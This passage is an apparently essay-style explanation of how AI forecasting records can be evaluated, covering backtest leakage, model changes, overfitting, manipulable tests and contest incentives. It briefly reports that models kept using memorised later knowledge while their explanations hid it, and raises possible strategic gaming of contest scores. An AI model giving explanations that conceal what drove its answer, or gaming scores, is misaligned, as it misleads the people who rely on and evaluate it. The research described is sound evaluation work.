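Profits look like convincing evidence of forecasting skill because traders compete for the same money. Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both companies, but his post gives no trading records that readers could check.

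The Kalshi figure would be strong evidence if it were documented. By the same reasoning as for the gambler who bet against Ben, a trader with no skill who buys at fair prices has at most a 35 in 2 million chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of ever turning $35 into $2 million. Even if a thousand such traders tried, the chance that any would succeed is below 2%. But the calculation assumes that nobody added money along the way and that the figure covers all the company's accounts.

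An AI could also make such a profit without better judgment about the future. Alexander notes that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for outdated prices, which would take people too long to be worthwhile. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived. As with the returns on Leo's fund, the profits could disappear without any change in skill.

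The better-documented results are worse. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had AI models trade real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that the six models on Kalshi started with $10,000 each and had all lost between 16% and 31% after 57 days. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two much larger groups of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users, including one group of 3,505 agents that traded real money for 21 days. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move.

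These losses do not prove that the models were poor forecasters. The average profit on a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is

probability of the event − price − fees.

Suppose Nora thinks an event has a 65% chance, the real chance is 61%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 60 cents plus a 2-cent fee. She expects to make 3 cents per contract but will lose 1 cent on average, though her forecast was only 4 points off. *Beyond Forecasting* therefore tests trading decisions separately by keeping the forecasts the same and changing only how the system bets. Its system also traded through a Polymarket account with a public profile, so outsiders can look up its bets. A public account is much better evidence than a founder's description of their results, provided that it is the only account.

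### What an average says about a single forecast

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate, on average, as small groups of expert forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months. Someone with a new question of that kind can reasonably give such a system's forecast about as much weight as the experts' forecast.

Forecasters with nearly equal average scores can still disagree widely on individual questions. In the Spring tournament the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The confidence interval implies that the gap on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with an average of 1.25. A gap of 18 points is the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and giving it 50%. If the bots forecast 50% for a new event and the professionals forecast 60%, the record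 gives almost no reason to prefer either forecast, and a number in between is probably better than both.

Alexander asked the systems from FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three probably relied on similar evidence and could be wrong for the same reason. Their records on other questions cannot show whether 7% was a good forecast for this one. The answer may be unclear even in 2040, because the United States does not routinely measure how many colds people catch.

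## What happens to a record when the model changes

A fund's past returns are weaker evidence of its future returns once its manager has left. The same problem arises more often with AI systems, because a developer can replace a system's model without changing the system's name.

### What a record belongs to

An AI forecast depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and on the software around the model, called a harness. The harness supplies the prompt, runs web searches, limits how long the model can work and may combine several models' forecasts. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing forecasting systems, therefore describes what it measures as the joint behaviour of model and harness. Its definition of a complete test run lists the model, its training cutoff, the questions, the prompt format, the limits on steps and searches, and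 the rules for reading and scoring answers.

*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a test in which FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, ran the same models with the same prompts and questions in its own harness and in the model vendors' harnesses. GPT-5.5 did better in its vendor's harness by 0.009 on a scale like the Brier score, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high effort, but at maximum effort it did worse in its vendor's harness by 0.007, mostly because of questions about events 60 days away.

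A good harness can matter as much as a newer model. In a Fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate harnesses scored 5 to 11 more points per question than a plain bot. Metaculus estimates that this advantage was equivalent to about nine months of progress at the rate models were improving.

A record belongs to a particular combination of weights, prompt, tools, data sources and any ensemble, and changing any of these can break its continuity. Users may not notice some of these changes. According to Paleka and colleagues, most vendors leave a version's weights alone after release but can still edit its hidden instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's chat app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024. A search engine can also change how it ranks pages, or a vendor can withdraw one of the models in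 an ensemble.

Developers also change their systems on purpose. Metaculus invites newcomers to enter an early version of a bot and improve it during the tournament, so a single score may cover several versions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI refined its search process and data sources between January and July 2026. Its ForecastBench entry is named Cassi-2026-05-10, and the date helps readers tell which version earned the score.

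A developer can check how much a change matters by giving both versions the same open questions and comparing their forecasts. If no forecast moves by more than 1 percentage point, the average Brier scores can't differ by more than 0.02, and the gap will usually be much smaller.

### Records that outlast their models

ForecastBench puts a new system on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. The system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. GPT-5, for instance, made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to join the main leaderboard on 20 October, according to Bastani and colleagues.

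The Institute studied how quickly rankings settle before choosing 50 days. Dominus reports that, for market questions, the stability of the rankings levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9 (presumably a correlation with later rankings), and that after 50 days about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there. Luck alone would keep 25% there, so the early rankings are informative. As with superforecasters, though, the order of the top few is less reliable than the division between strong and weak.

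The Institute calls its preliminary results "robust" too, but they cover only dataset questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment objected to people citing the preliminary leaderboard as evidence of parity while superforecasters still ranked first on the main one. More dataset questions would not have settled that disagreement, because the systems were weak on market questions.

A system's rank can also change while the system and its forecasts stay the same. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examined leaderboards for models that extend numerical series, such as electricity demand. Some rank models by their average place across many tests, so adding a new model can lower the rank of older ones that nobody has rerun. On one of these leaderboards, GIFT-Eval, chance could explain the difference between every pair of neighbours in the top ten. Telling typical neighbours apart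 would take about 48 times as many datasets.

The mismatch between records and models is much worse for long-range questions. A ForecastBench (2025) conference presentation lists forecasts for up to ten years ahead. If GPT-5 made a five-year forecast in August 2025, nobody can score it until August 2030, when almost nobody will use GPT-5. FutureSearch was already testing GPT-5.5 by summer 2026. By the earlier estimate, collecting enough one-year forecasts to detect a 10-point error could take nine years, and many generations of models would come out in that time.

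When a model changes, users can keep using the old version, give the new one partial credit for its predecessor's record, or test the new one on past events.

### Keeping the old version

People who use an open-weight model can store the weights and run the same version for as long as they like, while users of a hosted model depend on the vendor to keep offering that version.

Metaculus warns that a frozen model's accuracy will decline as its training data ages. It cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark on which models' performance fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Letting the models look up recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Age may matter less for some tasks. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) cites a study of next-day share returns that found no evidence that newer model versions did better than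 the ones they replaced.

Freezing a model also means giving up improvements. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. On that trend, someone who kept a leading model for two years would fall about 0.03 behind. For most uses that is a lot of accuracy to give up for a well-documented record, so it may be better to run the old version alongside the new one until the new one has its own results.

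### Giving the new version partial credit

An old model's record is still evidence about its replacement, particularly if the developer kept most of the system. Evaluators can give that record less weight once the model changes, and reduce the weight further as the new model's own results arrive.

Suppose the old version's Brier score was better than a benchmark's by 0.020, on average, over 900 independent questions. The lead on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the standard error of the average is 0.15 / √900 = 0.005. The developer then replaces the model. Judging by earlier replacements, such a change shifts the average lead up or down with a standard deviation of 0.015. The best initial guess for the new version's lead is still 0.020, but the variance of that guess is

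0.005² + 0.015² = 0.00025.

A record of n questions has a variance of 0.15² / n, so the 900 old questions leave as much uncertainty as 90 new ones would.

Now suppose the new version answers 100 questions and only ties with the benchmark. The updated estimate of its lead is

(90 × 0.020 + 100 × 0) / (90 + 100) ≈ 0.009.

Treating the two versions as the same system would have given 0.018, and ignoring the old record would have given 0.

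A longer record from the old model would add little. Even a million old questions would be worth only about 100 new ones, because they can't reduce the uncertainty about how much the replacement shifted the lead. If replacements typically shifted the lead by only 0.005, though, the original 900 questions would be worth 450 new ones.

The weak point is the estimate of the typical shift, because it relies on a handful of earlier replacements and shifts can vary a lot. The Brier score improved by 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by only 0.0005 in FutureSearch's tests. Newer models tend to be better, so one could also raise the initial guess, but Merrill and colleagues found an exception in long-range forecasts of explosive growth.

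### Testing the new version on the past

In a backtest, a system forecasts events that have already happened, supposedly using only information from before they happened. FutureSearch's benchmark has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the question resolved. A new version of a system can answer all the questions within hours for about $2,000, while a few hundred live questions would take months to resolve.

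FutureSearch gives every version the same questions and pages, so it can compare versions question by question. On 1,810 questions, its own system beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, give or take 0.003. The company says its backtests rank systems in much the same order as live questions do.

A backtest becomes misleading if information about the outcomes reaches the system. This is called leakage, and it can happen through the choice of questions, through search results or through the model's training.

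### Leakage through the questions

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that gets this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the testers could already know the answer only if she had died.

This example comes from Paleka and colleagues, who found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. A system that scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on those it can answer by logic would average 0.18 if 10% of the questions were of the second kind. That improvement of 0.02 is more than a year's progress on ForecastBench. The effect on rankings would be smaller if all systems exploited the flaw equally.

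Writing questions from later news reports creates another clue to the answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a system that recognises this kind of question can guess yes.

To measure such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the dataset's questions and tested it on later ones, without letting it look anything up. They report over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions in the main text, and up to 80% in an appendix on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. The same method got only 55% on ordinary questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

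One recommendation is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. When questions are written from news reports, it helps to add similar ones with the opposite answer, but many of the questions will still be oddly specific.

### Leakage through search results

Many backtests let systems search the web with a date filter meant to exclude pages published after a cutoff. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). Google returned at least one page containing major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

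A web page can contain information from after its listed date. A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023 because its owners kept updating it. An article from 2016 appeared next to a link to news from December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal what happened later. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war suggests that there was no war by 2024.

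El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions, each chosen because at least one page revealed the answer. The model had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks, and 0.244 with no pages, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. The effect would be smaller on an average question, because these were selected for having leaks.

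Filtering the search results again helps. Ma and colleagues used a second AI model to remove pages with later information, and an audit found leakage in only 1.37% of the remaining results. But their systems could make four searches with five results each. If leaks occurred independently, about 24% of the runs that used all twenty results would still contain at least one leak.

Saving pages in advance, as FutureSearch does, keeps out later edits, but the search software may still have learned from later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest using older search models or simple word matching, though these would probably find less useful pages.

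### Leakage through training

The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Testers usually try to avoid this by asking only about events after the model's stated training cutoff, but that date may be inaccurate. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues changed the cutoff in the prompt to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

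Either remedy leaves fewer questions, and the supply is already shrinking because developers release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. Most of those left are short-range, because they have to resolve between the cutoff and the day of the test. Testers can't make up the shortage by using older questions and telling the model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed only about 48% of the models' advantage on questions from before their cutoffs.

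Older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on later questions, whose answers neither model could have seen, so DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the late 2024 questions seems to come from memory rather than skill.

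A model's explanation does not reliably show whether its forecast drew on knowledge of later events. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the explanations did not mention later events, yet the advantage persisted. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits an explanation into claims, dates each one and has the model try again if any claim relies on later information. Methods like this cannot catch knowledge that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

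### Models trained only on older text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to judge whether 61,290 headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, then simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news.

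When each headline was judged by a model trained only on earlier years, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20. It was 3.65 when the 2024 model judged all the headlines. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge of the future, since their models from different years have similar general abilities.

Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date let researchers test forecasts over long periods. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model whose training text stops in 1999, which leaves more than two decades of later events to forecast. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* points out that the search tools need cutoffs too, or they can give the model later information.

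The main drawback is that the published models are weak. One of the larger efforts, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), reached 4 billion parameters and approached the language comprehension of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) lists a commercial series that includes a version with more than 500 billion parameters. Even a strong dated model's record would apply only to that model. Its results can show how much leakage inflates a backtest, but they can't replace a test of the model people want to use.

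### Choosing the best of many backtests

A backtest without any leakage can still exaggerate a system's skill if the developer tries many versions and keeps the best one. Some versions will do well on the test questions by luck, and the more versions the developer tries, the more luck will inflate the best score.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), give a formula for how good the best of N worthless investment strategies should look. It also applies to forecasting systems. If none of the N variants is really an improvement, and each one's measured improvement has a standard error of σ, the best one should appear to be an improvement of about

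σ × [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718 and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose the backtest has 400 independent questions and the difference per question has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ = 0.1 / √400 = 0.005.

| Worthless variants tried | Best result, in standard errors | Apparent improvement in Brier score |
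|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.016 |

A developer who tries 1,000 worthless prompts can therefore expect to find one that seems to offer a year's progress. The result would also pass an ordinary significance test, which assumes a single attempt. The formula assumes the variants are independent, and similar prompts would produce a smaller effect. But a team that keeps every small change that seems to help, and builds on it, may accumulate more luck than the table suggests.

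Larger benchmarks reduce the problem. FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is 0.010, and its margin of error implies a standard error of about 0.0015. With that standard error, the best of 1,000 variants with no real improvement would appear to gain about 0.005 by chance, or half the lead. Picking the luckiest variant is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, although repeated tuning could explain more of it.

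Developers can guard against overfitting by recording how many versions they tried and setting aside some questions for a single final test. A live test is safer still, because nobody can tune a system to outcomes that don't exist yet. Metaculus describes a prompt that matched the site's community forecast more closely than the original prompt did. In the Fall 2025 tournament, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original. Overfitting may explain the lower score, but the community forecast may also have been a poor target.

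FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit its own benchmark and treats live tournaments as the real test. When the company published its account, its bot ranked first out of 163 in Metaculus's Summer 2026 tournament. A live test means waiting for outcomes again, but a developer who has already used backtests to choose a version only has to wait for that version's results.

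## How a good record can arise without skill

A live test keeps leaked answers out of a record, but a forecaster without skill can still end up with a good one. Some are lucky, as some winners of large tournaments are. Others may choose which of their forecasts people see, or tailor their forecasts to the test rather than to the facts.

### Showing only the successes

In a well-known story, a stockbroker writes to 1,024 strangers about a share. He tells half of them that it will rise during the week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 people who got the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row.

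A broker writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, splitting them the same way, until one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. This run is no evidence of skill, because the scheme was certain to produce one for somebody, whatever the share did. But someone guessing would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the person who received them may be ready to hand over her savings. The broker's complete record is 2,046 letters, of which exactly half were correct.

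A good record can also arise without either skill or deceit. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) points out that if investors test 100 funds at the usual 5% threshold, about five will seem to beat the market even if none of them can. The paper also tests the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and gets a p-value of 0.00095, which looks impressive. But people pick out Berkshire because it did so well. If it was the best of 500 shares, the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 500, giving 0.475, which is far above the 5% threshold.

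The remedy is to register every forecast publicly in advance. The broker's scheme would then fail, because everyone could see his contradictory predictions. He could still open 1,024 accounts under different names and register one sequence of predictions in each, so the register also has to show who is behind each account. If it doesn't, people can ignore the past successes that attracted their attention and count only new forecasts. The broker's last customer could ask for ten more predictions before paying, and the broker would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

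### Calibration without knowledge

Registration does not help if an ignorant forecaster can pass the test. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that this is possible when the test is calibration. Suppose Paula knows nothing about the weather but has to state a probability of rain every morning. If she chooses her forecasts partly at random, she can guarantee that they become as close to calibrated as she likes in the long run, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. Clara, by contrast, said 50% every time and was calibrated only because half the events happened.

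She does need the randomness. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry whenever she said 50% or more. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. An opponent who knows her method but not today's random choice cannot do this.

The proof can treat forecasting as a game in which Nature tries to make Paula's calibration error as large as possible over a long, fixed number of days. Suppose first that Nature must announce its plan for the weather, including any random elements. Paula can then work out the chance of rain each day and forecast that, which will leave her well calibrated. Now suppose Paula must announce her plan first. By the minimax theorem, going first in a finite game between two players with opposite interests is no disadvantage on average if both can randomise.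 Paula must therefore have a random plan that works about as well when Nature goes second, and so works against every possible sequence of weather.

Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating* that some plans of this kind are very simple. In one, Paula forecasts only multiples of 10% and tracks whether it has rained more or less often than forecast after each number. It cannot rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. So there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 50%, where it has not rained too rarely after the lower one or too often after the higher one. Paula picks one of these two at random. Rain would correct her record at 50% but worsen it at 40%, and a dry day would do the opposite. If she picks each number with the right probability, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whether or not it rains. Her errors then stay small compared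 with the number of days, and a finer set of numbers makes them smaller.

Forecasts made this way can be calibrated but useless. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. Paula has no method that guarantees good discrimination, because telling wet days from dry ones requires knowledge of the weather.

Users can, by contrast, add calibration themselves. Whenever an expert forecasts a 70% chance of rain, users can replace that number with the frequency of rain after her earlier 70% forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least her calibration error, even if the weather changes arbitrarily.

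### The problem with tests that every expert passes

Calibration is one of many tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended this result to every test that meets three conditions: the test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of observations, the verdict depends only on the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, whatever process generates the outcomes. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing can randomise their forecasts in a way that passes with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

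In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, for tests that may take longer but whose verdict at any date does not depend on what the forecaster would have predicted later. Their *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, published the same year, drops that restriction. The forecaster submits a whole theory at the start, giving a probability for each day after every possible history. The only condition on the test is that a true theory passes with probability at least 1 − ε. An ignorant forecaster can still avoid rejection for any number of periods chosen in advance, with a probability as close to 1 − ε as she likes.

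The result also holds when the tester allows only some theories, as long as the permitted set is convex and compact. Convex means that the set includes every mixture of any two theories in it, such as the theory that a coin toss decides which of the two is true. Compact means, roughly, that the set includes the limits of its own sequences. The set of all theories meets both conditions, and so does the set of theories in which the order of outcomes does not matter.

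If the forecaster knew the process that generates the data, she could submit the true theory and pass the test. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a random plan that passes even if she must commit to it before knowing the process. She needs to know the test, though, and the proof shows only that such a plan exists, not how to find it in practice. The results also depend on the tester being willing to pass an expert whatever the process is. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) points out that most statistical work assumes much more about how the data arise.

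### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Judging by total score helps, but requiring a forecaster to beat a benchmark is not enough. Pomatto gives an example that can be illustrated with ten coin tosses. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. Unless the sequence she picked comes up, she gets a better log score than the benchmark, because she gave the actual outcome a slightly higher probability. She has a 99.9% chance of beating the benchmark, whichever sequence comes up.

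Her winning margin is tiny, so the tester can require a larger one. If she has to beat the benchmark by a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, and the benchmark is right, she has at most a 5% chance of passing, by the same reasoning as for the gambler who bet against Ben. But a true expert would also fail if the coin were fair, because her forecasts would match the benchmark's. The test avoids the impossibility results by giving up their condition that every expert should pass. Pomatto shows that a test can reliably pass experts and still catch ignorant forecasters only if the tester can rule out some theories beforehand, so that some average of the remaining theories makes forecasts very different from those of each theory on its own. A likelihood-ratio test against that average can then both pass experts and catch ignorant forecasters.

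A tester can also demand a full theory and set no deadline. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that a true theory passes with certainty and that no random plan can pass on every sequence. The test uses the theory's predictions for histories that never occurred, which ordinary scores ignore. The expert must therefore supply many probabilities, 1,023 for ten successive yes-or-no events and more than a billion for thirty. The protection is also limited, because an ignorant forecaster who can list a hundred ways the world might work can still prepare a random plan that will probably pass if any of them is right. She can also delay rejection for as many periods as she chooses.

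Comparing experts with each other is a less demanding test. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes "cross-calibration", which groups days by the forecasts of all the experts and checks each expert's forecasts within each group. If one expert keeps saying 40% on days when another says 30%, at least one of them will fail, because it cannot rain on both 40% and 30% of those days. In the long run, a true expert is certain to pass, while someone bluffing alongside a true expert fails under most, in a technical sense, of the processes that might be generating the weather. Even if no true expert takes part, a stricter version of the test will almost never pass two bluffers at once, but this version also fails some true experts.

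Cross-calibration needs a lot of data, because two experts who each use ten different numbers create up to 100 groups of days, and three create up to 1,000. The experts also have to announce their forecasts at the same time, or a bluffer could copy someone who knows more, just as a weak system can copy the market price.

Another approach is to offer a contract that only experts would want to accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that this fails if expertise is only what someone already knows, because any contract that every expert would accept also appeals to every bluffer. It can work if expertise is knowing how to find things out.

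In an example based on one by Whitmeyer and Zhang, a treatment has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, and an expert can run a pilot study that indicates the right figure three times out of four. The contract pays $450, but the adviser must name the less likely result, success or failure, and pay a $1,000 penalty if it occurs. A bluffer who thinks both results equally likely expects to lose $50. An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study, which lowers the risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and expects to make $75 before the cost of the study. But a more confident bluffer, who believes that failure has only a 40% chance, expects to make $50 and will accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all bluffers. Their own contract also assumes that people care only about their average payoff.

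### Hidden rare losses

The forecaster who declared one sequence impossible made a small gain almost every time but took a small risk of total failure. Fund managers can use the same strategy to make money. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), a man called Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts at their fair price of $100,000 each. Each contract pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance occurs, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Oz puts all the money in government bonds that pay 4%.

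If the event does not occur, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does, only about $4.5 million is left. Oz has no skill, but he has a 59% chance of getting through five years without the event occurring. Even allowing for the chance that it does, he can expect to earn over $19 million in fees over the five years.

More modest returns are easier to fake. A manager without skill can only make bets that are fair on average. To multiply the fund by 1.04 relative to the market with probability p, and lose everything otherwise, he needs

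p × 1.04 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,

so p = 1/1.04, or about 96%. The chance of doing this five years in a row is 1.04⁻⁵, or about 82%. No other strategy does better, because an amount that cannot fall below zero and has an average of 1 can reach 1.04⁵ with a probability of at most 1.04⁻⁵. The table gives the same limit for other returns and periods.

| Excess return each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
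|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 4% | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports would not help, since the manager could fake a small gain every day with the same overall chance of success.

Foster and Young proved in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying payment doesn't solve the problem, because a manager who fakes 3% a year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years.

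Penalties fail for a less obvious reason. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million, which he loses if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can beat the market by 4% a year could invest that money himself and gain an extra $2.17 million over five years, so he will run the fund only if his fee is higher than that. An unskilled manager has an 82.2% chance of collecting the fee and a 17.8% chance of losing the deposit. With a fee of $2.17 million, he would expect to win

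0.822 × $2.17 million ≈ $1.78 million

and to lose

0.178 × $10 million = $1.78 million.

He breaks even at exactly the fee that the skilled manager requires, so any fee that attracts one attracts the other. (A cautious manager might still be put off by the risk of losing the deposit.)

Statistical tests can badly overrate a fund that earns steady returns by risking ruin. Foster, Stine and Young invented a fund that earned an extra 2% every six months at the risk of bankruptcy, and compared it with Berkshire Hathaway. The usual test gave Berkshire a t-statistic of 3.9 and the invented fund 17. The test estimates risk from how much returns have varied so far, and the invented fund's huge loss had not happened yet.

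One proposed test allows for hidden losses. In its simplest form, a fund must grow twentyfold relative to the market to pass at the 5% level, which would take 76 years at 4% a year above the market. A more sensitive version calculates returns as if money had been borrowed to enlarge the investment, and it gave the p-value of 0.00095 for Berkshire.

Transparency about a fund's positions can help investors see the risk before a disaster. Anyone who could see Oz's 111 contracts could work out that a single event would wipe out the fund. But Foster and Young warn that it is extremely hard to design measures of risk that a manager cannot get around with more complicated contracts.

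Forecasters can hide rare losses too. Suppose Quinn gives 0% to fifty independent disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 61% chance that none of them happens, and Quinn then has a perfect score and beats everyone who honestly said 1%. But unlike a record of returns, a full record of forecasts shows the risks the forecaster took, so a reader can see the fifty forecasts of 0% and ask whether anyone could be that sure.

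### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest, they may want only to beat everyone else. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Rosa believes an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival will say 90%. If Rosa says 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

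Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer.

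The temptation to give extreme forecasts is greatest when many questions depend on one event. Suppose a contest asks about fifty policies that will be adopted if the Republican wins and not otherwise, and each candidate has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A contestant who says 100% every time scores 0 if the Republican wins and 1 if the Democrat does. Her expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but she has a 50% chance of a perfect score. If another contestant says 0% every time, one of the two will get a perfect score, so the honest forecaster cannot win.

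This can distort the results even if nobody gambles on purpose. If a hundred systems have different biases, those that happen to be overconfident in the right direction will rank highest. Paleka and colleagues could not tell whether language models were adopting such strategies deliberately, and doubted that the models were consistent enough to do so.

*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) raises concerns about the incentives on platforms including Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. The superforecaster title was also a kind of prize, but gambling for it is unlikely to explain why its holders stayed accurate in later seasons.

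The simplest solution is to pay all forecasters according to their scores, but organisers often prefer one large prize, which attracts more attention and is easier to pay. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins that prize, honesty cannot always be strictly the best strategy. They therefore propose a lottery in which better scores buy better chances. With two forecasters and one event, the first one's chance of winning is

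½ × (1 + second forecaster's Brier score − first forecaster's Brier score).

Rosa now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly says 80%, and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. But the better forecaster wins only slightly more than half the time. With many events, organisers can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If there are enough events, that will almost certainly be the best forecaster. Honesty remains the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which rules out fifty questions about one election.

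The lotteries also need far more events than an ordinary contest between honest forecasters, and the gap widens roughly in proportion to the number of contestants. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) knew of no important competition that had used them. Their paper, *WOMAC*, suggests scoring people against a combined forecast from the most accurate of the other contestants instead of against the outcomes. Someone who said 6% about an event that unexpectedly happened might be compared with a group forecast of 4%, and would lose very little. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under their method, and a contestant who knew something the others did not could lose points for being right.

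### Forecasters who know which questions count

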